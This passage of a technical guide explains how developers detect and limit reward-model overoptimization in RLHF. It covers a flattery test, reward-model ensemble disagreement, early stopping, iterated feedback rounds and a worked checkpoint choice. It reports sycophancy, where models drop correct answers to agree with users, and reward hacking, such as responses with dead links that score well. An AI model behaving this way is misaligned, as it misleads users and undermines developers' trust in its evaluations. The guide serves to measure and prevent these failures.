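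The developer can test for flattery by asking questions with known answers, such as simple arithmetic, with and without a user's wrong opinion in the prompt. The test measures how often the model changes a correct answer to agree with the user, and requires no preference labels. It is worth running even if the training data seem unrelated to flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that a trained model's rate of flattery was related to the difference between the rates of the two models that supplied its training responses.

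### Disagreement among reward models

The developer can also train several reward models and see whether they disagree more about a candidate policy's responses than about the reference policy's. Greater disagreement suggests that the candidate's responses are unlike those the reward models were trained on, which makes their scores less reliable. The reward models should have different starting weights and, if possible, different base models and samples of annotators.

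This check detects only errors that differ between the reward models. Suppose each score contains a shared error with a variance of 0.3 and a separate error with a variance of 0.5. Averaging five models reduces the total error variance from 0.8 to 0.4, but adding more models cannot bring it below 0.3.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested such groups, called ensembles, as training rewards. One version used the average score of reward models from successive rounds of feedback, and another used the lowest score. With reward models of 70 million parameters, the average did no better than the latest model alone. Both versions improved considerably at 160 million parameters. The paper cites earlier work that found ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it.

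These experiments don't show how often disagreement would reveal a bad candidate. A rise in disagreement is a reason to prefer a more cautious model, but low disagreement is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### When to stop a run

A developer who evaluates checkpoints during training can stop a reinforcement learning run when the evaluation score falls twice in a row and keep the best checkpoint, which is the rule used in *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). All of the paper's tests were simulations with artificial training curves. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement learning runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept improving.

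In the main test, 98% of the runs that the rule stopped were overoptimizing. The rule caught 99% of all overoptimizing runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the overoptimizing runs and wrongly stopped 25% of the healthy ones.

The results got worse as the evaluation scores became noisier:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Stopped runs that were overoptimizing | Overoptimizing runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
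|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 89% | 7% |
| 0.12 | 81% | 70% | 14% |

If the evaluation score is a win rate corrected for a flip rate of 0.16, keeping the noise at 0.05 takes about 216 comparisons per checkpoint. Evaluating more often saved more of the planned computation: 24% when evaluating after every 5% of training, 10% after every 15%, and less than 1% after every 30%.

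The simulation assumes that evaluation scores equal true quality plus independent random noise. If annotators share a bias, their scores may keep rising after true quality has started to fall, in which case the rule would never stop the run. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing evidence is tests on real training records.

### Collecting feedback in rounds

A developer can collect new comparisons of the trained model's own responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again, instead of looking for one safe stopping point. Wolf and colleagues simulated four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts.

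After one round, gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the reference policy, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. That approach also uses the most data, but this doesn't fully explain the improvement, because later rounds did much better than the first even when Wolf and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant. New comparisons probably help because they cover responses that the current policy gives.

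Restarting each round from the reference policy was the most reliable approach. When training continued from the previous round's policy, early damage was hard to undo, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A developer using this method should therefore keep the reference policy.

The gold model provided all the labels, so the simulation doesn't test biases that human annotators share. If annotators prefer responses with dead links, each new round will train the reward model to score those responses higher. The developer can also use annotators' comparisons of candidate models as training data for the next round, but then needs new prompts to evaluate the result.

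### The team's decision

The hypothetical team can now choose a model by training with the exact probability of each recorded label, starting from the library's default β of 0.1, and stopping when the KL divergence reaches the team's limit.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | At most 0.16, or 0.27 if mistakes cluster on hard pairs | Estimate from the 2,000 double-labelled pairs |
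| Flip rate in the loss | 0.10 | Assumption, below the limit of 0.16 |
| Reliability, ρ | 0.6 | Estimate from the last layer of a reward model, excluding shared errors |
| Best distance with perfect rewards, K₀ | 10 nats | The team's own judgment |
| KL budget, K | 6 nats | ρ · K₀ |
| Most distance the labels can support | 8 nats | Assumption, since nobody knows how far labels on one prompt help with another |

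The team uses decoding-time realignment to produce three more candidates, at 1.5, 3 and 12 nats. If rewards are normally distributed, KL divergence is proportional to λ², so the corresponding λ values are about 0.5, 0.7 and 1.4. The 12-nat model is well over the budget, and the team includes it to see whether the annotators notice overoptimization.

Annotators make 1,000 new comparisons between each pair of neighbouring models, which gives each win rate a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

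| Models | Wins for the second model | Wins at equal length | Other checks on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3 nats | 57% | 56% | No change |
| 3 and 6 nats | 55% | 54% | No change |
| 6 and 12 nats | 54% | 49% | More dead links, more flattery, and more disagreement among reward models |

The team chooses the 6-nat model. Its observed win rate of 55% over the 3-nat model corresponds to a true rate between 55% and 57% for flip rates from zero to 0.16, ignoring sampling error. The team would have chosen the 12-nat model if it had compared only win rates. It records that it hasn't tested for shared biases other than length, flattery and dead links.
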